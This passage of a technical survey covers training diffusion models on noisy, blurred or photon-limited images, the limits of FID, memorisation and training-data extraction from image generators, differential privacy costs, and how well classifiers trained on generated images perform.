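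In training, the program draws a noisy image $x_n$, picks a level above $\sigma_n$, adds the missing noise to get $x_t$, and adjusts the network $h_\theta$ to reduce

$$\big\|\alpha\,h_\theta(x_t,t)+(1-\alpha)\,x_t-x_n\big\|^2 .$$

This error includes the rescaling, so the network's output is the estimate of the clean image. The method requires knowing $\sigma_n$, and it becomes sensitive to estimation errors when the total noise level is close to $\sigma_n$. In the example, a total variance of 0.011 makes $1/\alpha$ equal to 11, so any error in the estimated added noise is multiplied by eleven.

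### Below the noise level of the data

To produce a clean image, the model has to keep removing noise until none is left. It has no training inputs with noise below $\sigma_n$, because the experimenter can add noise to an image but can't take it away.

One option is to use the network at noise levels below $\sigma_n$ anyway and hope that it extrapolates. Another is truncated sampling, which stops at $\sigma_n$ and returns the network's estimate of the clean image, a blurry average.

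A consistency loss is meant to train the model at the missing noise levels. If the model continues denoising from the pixel value 0.9 in small random steps, different runs reach different values, and the model makes a new estimate of the clean pixel from each. These estimates have to average 0.7, the model's first estimate, because that was already the average over all the clean values that could have produced 0.9. Training penalises any mismatch, while the noisy data constrain the estimates at the higher levels. *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* proves that if the model has learned the levels above $\sigma_n$ perfectly, only the correct denoiser has no mismatch at any level.

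*How Much Is a Noisy Image Worth?* (Daras et al.) compares the three options on models trained only on noisy images. The table gives FID, which measures how far the set of generated images is from the set of real ones (lower is better). Training on clean images gave an FID of 1.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.41 on ImageNet.

| Collection | Standard deviation of the noise | Extrapolation | Truncated sampling | Consistency loss |
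|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 8.78 | 4.53 | 2.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 25.55 | 7.55 | 3.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 60.73 | 12.12 | 11.93 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.26 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 6.23 | 3.67 | 2.99 |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 18.08 | 6.03 | 5.32 |

The consistency loss gave the best results in every row of the table, but on CIFAR-10 its advantage over truncated sampling had almost disappeared at a noise level of 0.2. It also made training two to three times slower, even on twice as many processors. ImageNet models lost less quality than CIFAR-10 models at the same noise level, which makes sense because ImageNet has more than twenty times as many images to average over.

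### Adding a few clean images

Daras and colleagues then found a much cheaper remedy. They trained more than 80 models on different mixtures of clean and noisy images. In a mixture, the clean images train the denoiser at every level and the noisy ones only at levels above their own noise, so no consistency loss is needed. At a noise of 0.2, the FIDs were:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ (faces) | ImageNet |
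|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| All noisy, with consistency loss | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |
| A clean tenth and nothing else | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| 10% clean and 90% noisy | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

The mixture nearly matched the result for all-clean data, although neither part gave good results alone. Longer training and other adjustments lowered the ImageNet figure to 1.55.

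However, this noise is mild. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the images have about 26 times the power of the noise. That is roughly equivalent to additive noise at $p=0.16$ in the digit experiments, while the centroid rule was tested at $p=0.97$. Anyone could recognise the objects in these pictures. The results show that a generator can learn from grainy images, but not whether it could learn from images that people cannot read.

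There is less evidence at stronger noise levels. On CIFAR-10, doubling the noise to 0.4 raised the FID of the mixture from 2.81 to 3.56. Keeping the noise at 0.2 but cutting the share of clean images to 1%, a few hundred photographs, gave 3.53. Both are far better than the 17.30 from training on a clean tenth of the dataset alone.

*Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* went further, to noise about 1.6 times as strong as the signal, and the FID stayed close to that of a model trained on clean images. But this was fine-tuning. The researchers started from Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model that had already trained on a huge number of ordinary pictures, and taught it to generate faces from noisy examples. It may have known what skin and hair look like beforehand. At noise about five times as strong as the signal, the FID was clearly worse even with the consistency loss. (The noise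 also made the model less likely to reproduce its training images, a use of noise that belongs with the question of memorisation.)

### What a noisy image is worth

The many mixtures allowed Daras and colleagues to estimate a price for noisy images. Let a clean image cost 1 and a noisy one $c$. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with 90% of the clean images and nothing else gave an FID of 2.07, which is better than the 2.42 from 30% clean and 70% noisy images at a noise of 0.2. The first dataset must therefore be worth at least as much as the second:

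$$0.9\ge 0.3+0.7\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\le \tfrac{6}{7}.$$

Many such comparisons together give upper and lower bounds on how many noisy images it takes to replace a clean one. At a noise level of 0.2, it takes between 1.5 and 1.75 on all three datasets. At 0.05, it takes between about 1.1 and 1.25.

These ratios apply only if at least a tenth of the images are clean. If 1.75 noisy images were always worth one clean image, an entirely noisy ImageNet would be worth 57% of the clean collection. Half of the clean collection gave an FID of 2.15, so the noisy one should score 2.15 or lower, but it scored 5.32. Noisy images are nearly as good as clean ones for one part of the task and almost useless for another, and a model can learn that second part when only a tenth of its images are clean.

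Daras and colleagues support this division of labour with a theorem about a much simpler problem. The unknown distribution consists of $k$ points in $d$-dimensional space. Each sample is one of the points plus Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 1 for "clean" samples and $\sigma$ for noisy ones. The learner has to find the points and how common each one is.

The procedure in the proof has two steps. It first finds the few directions in which the points differ, and then locates the points within that smaller space. With $n$ samples, of which a share $q$ is clean, the effective numbers of samples for the two steps are

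$$n_{\text{coarse}}=n\Big(q+\frac{1-q}{\sigma^{4}}\Big),\qquad n_{\text{fine}}=n\Big(q+\frac{1-q}{\sigma^{4k-2}}\Big).$$

With $k=3$ and $\sigma=2$, 100,000 noisy samples count as 6,250 clean samples for the coarse step but only 98 for the fine one. If a tenth of the 100,000 are clean, the figures rise to 15,625 and 10,088. The fine step doesn't get harder as the dimension $d$ grows, so a moderate number of clean samples is enough for it even when $d$ is very large.

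The exponent is large because telling $k$ points apart requires averages of powers of the data up to $2k-1$, and noise damages high powers most. Daras and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can do substantially better in the worst case.

The theorem explains the pattern in the experiments better than it explains the numbers. At a noise level of 0.2, a real clean image is worth fewer than two noisy ones, while the theorem allows ratios in the thousands. The theorem covers the hardest arrangements of points, and even its "clean" samples are noisy. The experiments support a roughly constant number of noisy images per clean image replaced, but they do not test the theorem's exponents.

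In principle, enough noisy images determine the distribution of clean images, because Gaussian noise never makes two different clean distributions look identical. But Lu, Yu and Lo (2025), in *SFBD-OMNI*, stress that undoing the noise also magnifies every error from having a limited sample. A guarantee for unlimited noisy data can therefore be of little practical use. They found that as few as 50 clean images help considerably. With other kinds of damage, clean images are indispensable. For example, greyscale photographs of faces show how facial structure varies, but no number of them would determine the colours.

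### Blurred, compressed and unrelated images

Most poor images on the internet are blurred, heavily compressed or badly lit, and no known formula describes the damage. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) handles these images by adding noise until the damage no longer matters. A sharp photograph and a blurred one differ mostly in fine detail, which noise hides first. Above some noise level the two are almost indistinguishable, so the blurred photograph can be treated as a noisy copy of a sharp one.

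The researchers find that level by training a classifier to tell good images from bad ones at every noise level. An image becomes usable at the level where the classifier is close to guessing. From that level up, the image is used in training as if it had arrived with that amount of Gaussian noise. This introduces a small bias but makes many more images usable.

Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Dataloops*, add a second round. They use the trained model to remove part of the noise from the poor images, label the results as less noisy than before, and train again. Both methods did well on CIFAR-10 when 90% of the photographs were damaged (FID, lower is better):

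| Damage to 90% of the images | Clean tenth only | All images treated as clean | Ambient Diffusion Omni | One round of Ambient Dataloops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 8.79 | 11.26 | 5.69 | 4.95 |
| Stronger blur | 8.79 | 45.32 | 6.08 | 5.36 |
| JPEG compression | 8.79 | 61.67 | 5.84 | 4.83 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 8.79 | 112.43 | 6.26 | 5.46 |

Throwing the damaged images away was better than treating them as clean, but using them only at high noise was better still. (A clean tenth of CIFAR-10 gave 17.30 in the earlier experiments and 8.79 here, so FIDs from different studies should not be compared directly.)

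Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues acknowledge that the second round cannot create information. They suggest it rearranges the existing information so that the next model learns more easily. Their measurements fit that explanation. After the second round, the restored photographs were hardly any closer to their clean originals, pixel by pixel, but the generated images improved as a collection. Removing too much noise from the training set made the results much worse, because the model then learned its own errors.

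Ambient Diffusion Omni also uses images of the wrong subject. At very low noise, a denoiser needs only a small patch around each pixel, and a patch of cat fur can look just like dog fur. With a tenth of a collection of dog pictures as training data, adding cat pictures only at low noise levels improved the FID for generated dogs from 12.08 to 8.92. Cat pictures don't help at intermediate noise levels, where the patches are large enough to show that the animal is a cat and the noise is too weak to hide it.

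The gains were smaller on real collections. In one large text-to-image dataset, 28% of the pictures came from an outdated generator. Ambient Diffusion Omni used those pictures only at high noise, which improved the FID from 12.37 to 10.61, and Ambient Dataloops lowered it to 10.06. Fine-tuning on only the best images reached 10.27, slightly better than Ambient Diffusion Omni, but the generated pictures were less varied.

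The method suits damage to fine detail. Fog, colour shifts and missing regions change the coarse content of an image, so hiding them takes far more noise, which leaves very little of the image.

### When no clean image exists

In some sciences, nobody can supply the clean tenth of the training images. A microscope that counts single photons must often work with very little light, because more would damage the sample. The noise in such images is not Gaussian, so the identity above does not apply. Kruse, Baldassari and Dokmanić (2026), in *Learning Clean Generative Processes from Noisy Measurements*, build the generator around photon counting. To make an image noisier, they keep each photon with a fixed probability and discard the rest. To generate an image, the model starts with no photons and adds them a few at a time, at rates it predicts for each pixel. A consistency loss trains the model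 to handle longer exposures than those in the data.

The first tests used simulated photon counts for CIFAR-10, with about 16 photons expected at a white pixel. Stopping generation at the exposure of the data gave an FID of 17.2 (lower is better). Continuing past that exposure gave 109 without a consistency loss and 8.2 with one. Other generators that were trained on the same counts but assumed Gaussian noise had FIDs more than six times as high as the photon model's. These tests were easier than real imaging in one respect, because the program redrew the noise on every pass.

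The microscope images of plant tissue had fixed noise. They averaged 0.04 to 0.07 photons per pixel, so the great majority of pixels were empty. The best available reference was the sum of 512 such frames of the same spot. Stopping at one frame gave an FID of 55.7 against these sums, and continuing with the consistency loss gave 44.7. An earlier method for the same data scored between 55.8 and 58.4.

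This is impressive for images that look like scattered dots, but the collection covers only four spots, with 512 frames each, and training included frames from the spot used in the evaluation. Having many frames of the same spot lets the model average out the noise, much as redrawing the noise does. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model could generate tissue it had never observed.

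Without clean images, it is hard to know whether generated detail is real. Kruse and colleagues used a sensible check on satellite radar images, where each recording can be split into two independent noisy halves. They had the model use one half to predict a range that should contain the brightness of each small block in the other half 90% of the time. The ranges contained it about 89% of the time. However, when the model continued to much cleaner images, it underestimated how much the details could vary. Kruse and colleagues have no rule for how far it is safe to continue.

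*Normalization-equivariant Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another way to train denoisers for noise levels below that of the data when all the images are noisy and come from a single instrument.

### What FID can miss

Nearly all these results depend on FID, which is not very sensitive to errors in fine texture. To compute it, a program passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

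$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID therefore also compares low-order statistics, but of features rather than pixels. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that training for object recognition also encourages a network to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice. Newer versions of FID that replace Inception with other general-purpose networks have much the same problem.

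In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) show that a generator can match real photographs on FID while its textures still differ measurably from real ones. They built a texture measure from a network trained to tell real textures from artificial ones, and applied it to a dozen ImageNet generators. RAR-XXL had an FID of 1.48, marginally better than the 1.49 for a second set of real photographs, but its texture distance was 0.98, compared with 0.11 for the photographs. VAR-d30 had a worse FID of 1.95 but less than half RAR-XXL's texture distance. The measure is new and its developers chose what counts as unnatural, but it agreed with human ratings of realism better than FID did.

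FID responds to obvious blur, as the poor scores for truncated sampling show. Small differences in FID are more doubtful evidence, such as the gap between 1.68 for the mixture of clean and noisy ImageNet images and 1.41 for clean ones. Daras and colleagues say that FID penalises errors in texture less than errors in structure, and offer this as one reason why so few clean images suffice. In a mixture, a model can learn the finest texture only from the clean tenth of the images, so its errors are most likely to be in that texture, where FID is least likely to detect them.

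Their images were also only 64 by 64 pixels, too small to contain much fur or fabric texture. At high resolution, FID also misses the finest detail, because the standard procedure shrinks every image to 299 by 299 pixels before the comparison. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) avoids this by splitting full-size images into frequency bands and comparing all but the lowest. Applying such a measure to large images from a generator trained with 90% noisy data would show how much fine detail the generator had learned.

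## Whether a useful model must memorise its training images

A model can be accurate without storing information about single images. A centroid classifier keeps only class averages, to which each image contributes very little. But large networks usually fit nearly every label in their training set, including wrong ones, which they can do only by learning something about individual images. Either this is a side effect of how they are trained, or good accuracy depends on it.

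### Subgroups that appear once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorising single examples is necessary for close to the best possible accuracy when a collection has many rare subgroups. The argument concerns labels. For a training set $S$, the memorisation of image $i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\sim S}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim S\setminus i}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

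where $h$ is a classifier trained on all of $S$ in the first term and on $S$ without image $i$ in the second. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the other cats are enough to get it right. A mislabelled photograph scores near 1 if the network fits its label. A high score does not mean that anyone could redraw the image from the network's weights.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 training images. Common subgroups make up 89% of all pictures. Another 1,000 subgroups, such as less common birds in odd poses, each make up one picture in 10,000, and 10,000 very rare subgroups each make up one in a million. Suppose too that a classifier always mislabels a subgroup unless it has learned from at least one image of it.

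A subgroup of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ images with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. That is about 0.37 for the uncommon subgroups and 0.01 for the very rare ones, so the training set should contain about 368 lone images of the first kind and 99 of the second. Memorising the 368 labels adds 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the other 99 add only about 0.01. But a single image is not enough to determine whether its subgroup is uncommon or very rare, so a classifier has to memorise all 467 labels or give up most of the gain.

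Feldman's theorem generalises this. The expected error is at least

$$\text{best possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of lone images mislabelled}),\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where the averages run over subgroups, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once. In the example it is $0.79/n$. Feldman calculates a case with 50,000 images and 50,000 subgroups, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the images are then the only ones of their subgroup, and each costs about $0.47/n$ if the classifier fails to fit it. With ten classes, guessing on all of them adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%.

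Some wrong labels are worth memorising for the same reason, since a model can't distinguish a lone image with a wrong label from one with a right label.

The theorem applies to near-optimal classifiers, but a classifier can be useful without being near-optimal. In the 10,000-image example, a classifier that memorised none of the lone images would still label about 92% of pictures correctly, compared with about 95% for one that memorised them all. The result also depends on how many rare subgroups real collections contain and how little a model can learn about them from the other images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far theoretical settings of this kind apply to typical datasets.

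### Measuring what single images contribute

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real collections. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), giving every network a random 70% of the training images so that they could compare the networks that had trained on a given image with those that hadn't. Retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs.

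About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorised images contributed slightly more to accuracy than random ones did.

The more direct evidence comes from pairs of images. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct answer on one particular test image by at least 15 percentage points:

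| Collection | Pairs found | Share of test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 0.33% | 31 of 33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 8.88% | 774 of 888 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 2.92% | 1,298 of 1,462 |

Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the CIFAR-100 training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The long-tail argument predicts this result. Some of the effect is an artefact of how people assembled the collections, because the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs.

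Memorisation made almost no difference on MNIST, where digits of one class vary little and each class has thousands of examples. This is consistent with class averages working well on noised digits. For varied photographs, memorised examples may also help in a way the pairs don't capture. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine features from several rare examples it has memorised.

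### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

Diffusion models have a stronger reason to memorise than classifiers do, because a generator gets its best training score by reproducing its training images. The best denoiser averages the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one, and in training these are only the $n$ training images. The lowest possible training error therefore belongs to

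$$\hat{x}(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_t-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big).$$

At high noise, many training images have similar weights, but as the noise falls, the one nearest to $x_t$ gets almost all the weight. Suppose the squared distances from $x_t$ to the two nearest training images differ by 2. At $\sigma_t=1$, the nearer image has 2.7 times the weight of the other. At $\sigma_t=0.1$, it has $e^{100}$ times the weight, so generation ends on that training image.

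A diffusion model that reached the minimum of its training objective would only reproduce its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the training set would have to grow exponentially with the number of pixels to avoid this. A diffusion model therefore produces new images only because its network doesn't reach that minimum.

### Training images recovered from generators

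Real networks don't reach that minimum, but they sometimes come close enough to reproduce training images. In the best-known demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) attacked an early version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated images. Different random starts normally produce different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They compared these pictures with the training set and found 109 near-copies, more than half of them photographs of a recognisable person.

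That is a tiny fraction of the training set, but the search covered only heavily duplicated images. Imagen, a larger model from Google, also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared just once in its training data, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such images. Sixteen smaller models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, together reproduced 1,280 photographs, or 2.5% of the collection. Removing near-duplicates before training only reduced the number to 986.

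Better generators tended to copy more, which led Nasr and colleagues to ask whether diffusion models are good because they memorise. They also correctly identified more than 70% of the photographs a diffusion model had trained on, with a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with under 20% in earlier work on classifiers.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found near-copies in newer systems, including some whose developers had removed duplicates. Attacks have also come to need less outside information. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 without captions or access to its training data. They added heavy noise to an image, had the model remove it, and repeated this thousands of times. One run settled on a room with a yellow chair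 for more than 2,000 rounds, with the same layout each time but changing artwork on the wall. Online shops use that picture as a template and paste different artworks onto the wall.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 dates from 2022, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much current generators store, but it shows that an earlier search can miss stored images. It is also unclear which images are most at risk. Nasr and colleagues could most easily identify training photographs that looked unlike the rest, but *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) argues that models tend to memorise typical images.

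### Two models with no images in common

Two models trained on different images can generate nearly identical pictures, which would be unlikely if their quality came mainly from copying. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from a collection of faces, trained pairs of models on separate sets of them, and had both models generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 images per set, each model reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the outputs looked like distorted versions of the training images. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set.

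The two models shared no training images, so their similarities must come from the statistics of faces and the way such networks learn. The agreement doesn't prove that either model learned the right distribution, because both could make the same mistake. It is also compatible with the extraction results, because a model can learn much the same distribution from either half of a collection and still store a few images that are unusual or appear hundreds of times.

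Whether a model memorises its training images depends on how long it is trained as well as how many images it has. Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set, while memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 faces, a model therefore reaches its best quality at about 100,000 steps and doesn't start memorising until about 300,000. With fewer than about 330 faces, these figures imply that memorisation starts before the model reaches its best quality.

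Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed memorisation even when every image was used at every step, so the delay does not come from repeating each image less often. They attribute it to the shape of the function the network has to learn. At low noise, the copying denoiser jumps abruptly from one training image to another, and networks learn smooth functions first. Their models had 1 to 16 million weights and used a simpler training method than most generators do. With the more common method, the same two stages appeared on artificial data, but after far fewer steps.

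### Memorising only at low noise

Stopping training early helps little when the training set has a few hundred images. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing memorisation only at the noise levels where the model doesn't need it.

Shah and colleagues adapt Feldman's argument to a denoiser. Suppose 100 bird species each make up one picture in $n$. At low noise, the species remain distinct and about 37 of them appear exactly once in the training set, so a good denoiser has to fit those images. At a noise level that hides the differences between species, they merge into one subgroup with about 100 examples. The coefficient $\tau_1$ then becomes small, so failing to fit any particular image adds little to the error. Shah and colleagues prove that subgroups merge this way when each one is a Gaussian cloud, and they expect something similar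 for more realistic data.

The training method splits the noise levels at a threshold $\sigma_n$:

1. Before training, the program makes one noisy copy of each image at level $\sigma_n$ and keeps it fixed.
2. Above $\sigma_n$, the model trains only on these copies, with the ambient diffusion identity from the previous section supplying the clean estimate.
3. Below $\sigma_n$, it trains on the clean images in the ordinary way.

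The noisy copies stay fixed so that the network can't average out the noise. At high noise, it can then memorise at most a noisy picture, which is hard to store because random noise has no pattern to compress. The broad composition of a generated image forms at high noise, so the composition should be new even if the model has memorised its training images at low noise.

The table compares this method with ordinary training and with training on noisy images alone, using faces from the FFHQ dataset. "Copies" is the percentage of generated faces whose similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9, the threshold Shah and colleagues chose to represent an exact copy.

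| Training faces | Ordinary: FID | Copies | Split method: FID | Copies | Noisy only: FID | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.21 | 47.9% | 15.05 | 29.9% | 27.92 | 10.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.26 | 33.9% | 11.30 | 7.5% | 25.57 | 6.5% |
| 3,000 | 6.42 | 0.5% | 6.46 | 0.4% | 16.28 | 0.4% |

With 300 faces, the split method produced fewer copies and slightly better images than ordinary training, so at least some of the ordinary model's memorisation was unnecessary. But nearly a third of the faces from the split method were still copies. Thresholds between 0.4 and 4 gave different balances between quality and copying, and one of them nearly matched the FID of ordinary training on 1,000 faces. With thresholds outside that range, the model behaved as it does under ordinary training. If the threshold is too low, most noise levels use clean images, and if it is too high, the model has already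 memorised much of the range in which composition forms.

Shah and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that under reasonable smoothness assumptions a model will not copy whole images if it memorises in the low-noise stage but not in the high-noise stage before it. Even if this is true, the model may copy fine detail, because it learns the low-noise stage from clean images with the ordinary objective. Shah and colleagues credit its sharp results partly to details copied from the training set. A similarity score for whole images could easily miss a copied patch of hair or fabric.

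The method also did little for text-to-image models on its own, because a caption can trigger a stored image regardless of the starting noise. It helped more when combined with methods that weaken the link between captions and images.

### Why noisy images are not automatically private

Shah and colleagues' method reduces copying of training images, but they say it has no privacy guarantee. An image too noisy for people to read may still contain enough information to identify it. With replacement noise at $p=0.97$, about 24 of the 784 pixels in a digit keep their exact values. Someone who already has the clean image may be able to use those pixels to match it to the noisy version.

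Differential privacy is the standard formal guarantee. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, define it for a randomised procedure $M$, such as training a network. For any two training sets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one entry, and any set $R$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(X)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in R]+\delta .$$

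A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon=1$, swapping one image for another can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At $\varepsilon=8$ the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak, although the actual leakage may be much smaller than the bound allows.

This definition limits memorisation directly. If a classifier labels a rare image correctly 10% of the time when another image replaces it in the training set, then at $\varepsilon=1$ training on the rare image itself can raise that rate to at most about 27%. By Feldman's argument, a private classifier must therefore lose accuracy on rare subgroups, and the loss can be much larger for groups of people with few examples.

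To give such a guarantee, the noise has to be in proportion to the largest effect that one image could have. For Gaussian noise and $\varepsilon$ below 1, a sufficient standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\Delta\,\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest possible change in the published numbers. If someone publishes noised digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, replacing one digit can change its 784 pixels by a total distance of up to $\sqrt{784}=28$. With $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon$ just under 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 136 in every pixel. The additive noise at $p=0.97$ in the earlier experiments comes to only about 10 on this scale. By the scaling law for class averages, learning equally well from the private digits would take well over a hundred times as many images.

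Two sets of noised images can look much alike even if only one has a privacy guarantee. *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026) trains classifiers on both kinds, but includes the kind without a guarantee only for illustration.

### What privacy costs

Adding noise during training usually harms a model's performance much less than adding noise to the images. In differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the program computes a weight change for each image, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, and adds noise in proportion to that limit. It also tracks the total privacy loss over all steps.

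The loss of accuracy can still be large. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=1$, while the same type of network exceeds 95% with ordinary training. The paper's own scheme reached 83.0%, but it protects privacy less than DP-SGD does at the same $\varepsilon$.

Training first on public images helps a lot if they resemble the private ones. Mokhtari and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=1$, though the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the ImageNet photographs. Pretraining helped less on medical images. On a collection of retina scans, a pretrained network had an AUC of about 0.69 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.81 at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 0.84 for the same network without privacy and 0.95 for the best non-private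 result they cite. Techniques that had raised the accuracy of private training on CIFAR-10 often didn't help on the scans.

Another option is to train a private generator and share its images. The generator's privacy guarantee also covers anything made from it, so people can then train ordinary classifiers on the synthetic images with no further loss of privacy. If the generator isn't private, its images can leak information about the training set. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own tests, found that for a collection of faces, sharing a classifier trained on synthetic images was safer than sharing the images, but that for chest X-rays, sharing the images could be safer.

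When Nasr and colleagues applied DP-SGD to a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 in 2023, training failed even at $\varepsilon$ around 50. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) reports much better results with a newer method. At $\varepsilon=10$, classifiers trained on its synthetic images were between 84.3% and 98.6% accurate on four collections. These accuracies were 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points lower than with the same method without privacy, and on average 3.4 points lower than for classifiers trained on the real images. However, at $\varepsilon=10$, differential privacy still allows one image to make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely.

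## How well classifiers trained on generated images work

Sharing a generator's images in place of the real ones makes sense only if they are good training data. To test this, researchers generate images for each class, label each image with the class in its prompt, and train a classifier on these images alone. They then compare its performance on real photographs with that of a classifier of the same design trained on the same number of real photographs.

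In 2019 Ravuri and Vinyals proposed comparing generators by training classifiers on their images. They found that classifiers trained on generated ImageNet images did much worse than those trained on photographs. In 2023 Azizi and colleagues improved classification accuracy with images from Imagen, a text-to-image model they had fine-tuned on the target dataset. Fan and colleagues (2024) studied how accuracy grows with the number of synthetic images. Geng and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach, searching Stable Diffusion's training collection for photographs of the classes they needed and training on those directly. The retrieved photographs consistently gave better classifiers than the generated images.

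### Newer generators, worse classifiers

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that generated images have become worse training data since 2022, even though they look far better. They had thirteen text-to-image generators each make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, from the class name alone, and then trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images. Random guessing would give 0.5% accuracy.

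| Training images | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
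| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Images from the oldest generator produced the best classifier, while those from one of the newest produced the worst. The decline was uneven, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both full-length 2023 models. The Turbo models and Flux-schnell, which are sped-up versions of other generators, did worse than the models they came from.

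The last column shows that the classifiers did learn to recognise generated images. The one trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised 98% of new pictures from Qwen-Image, but only 10% of photographs. Object detection and segmentation showed the same decline. On a measure of overlap with the correct outlines, a segmentation network scored 75.2 when trained on photographs, 49.3 when trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 12.6 when trained on Qwen-Image images.

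Generators that follow their prompts more closely tended to produce worse training data. One likely reason is that a class name specifies very little about the picture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues note that newer generators often show the whole object in the centre of the frame, against a blurred or plain background. Such a picture fits the prompt "goldfish", but a classifier trained only on such pictures may not recognise a goldfish half hidden behind weeds.

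### Texture, layout and variety

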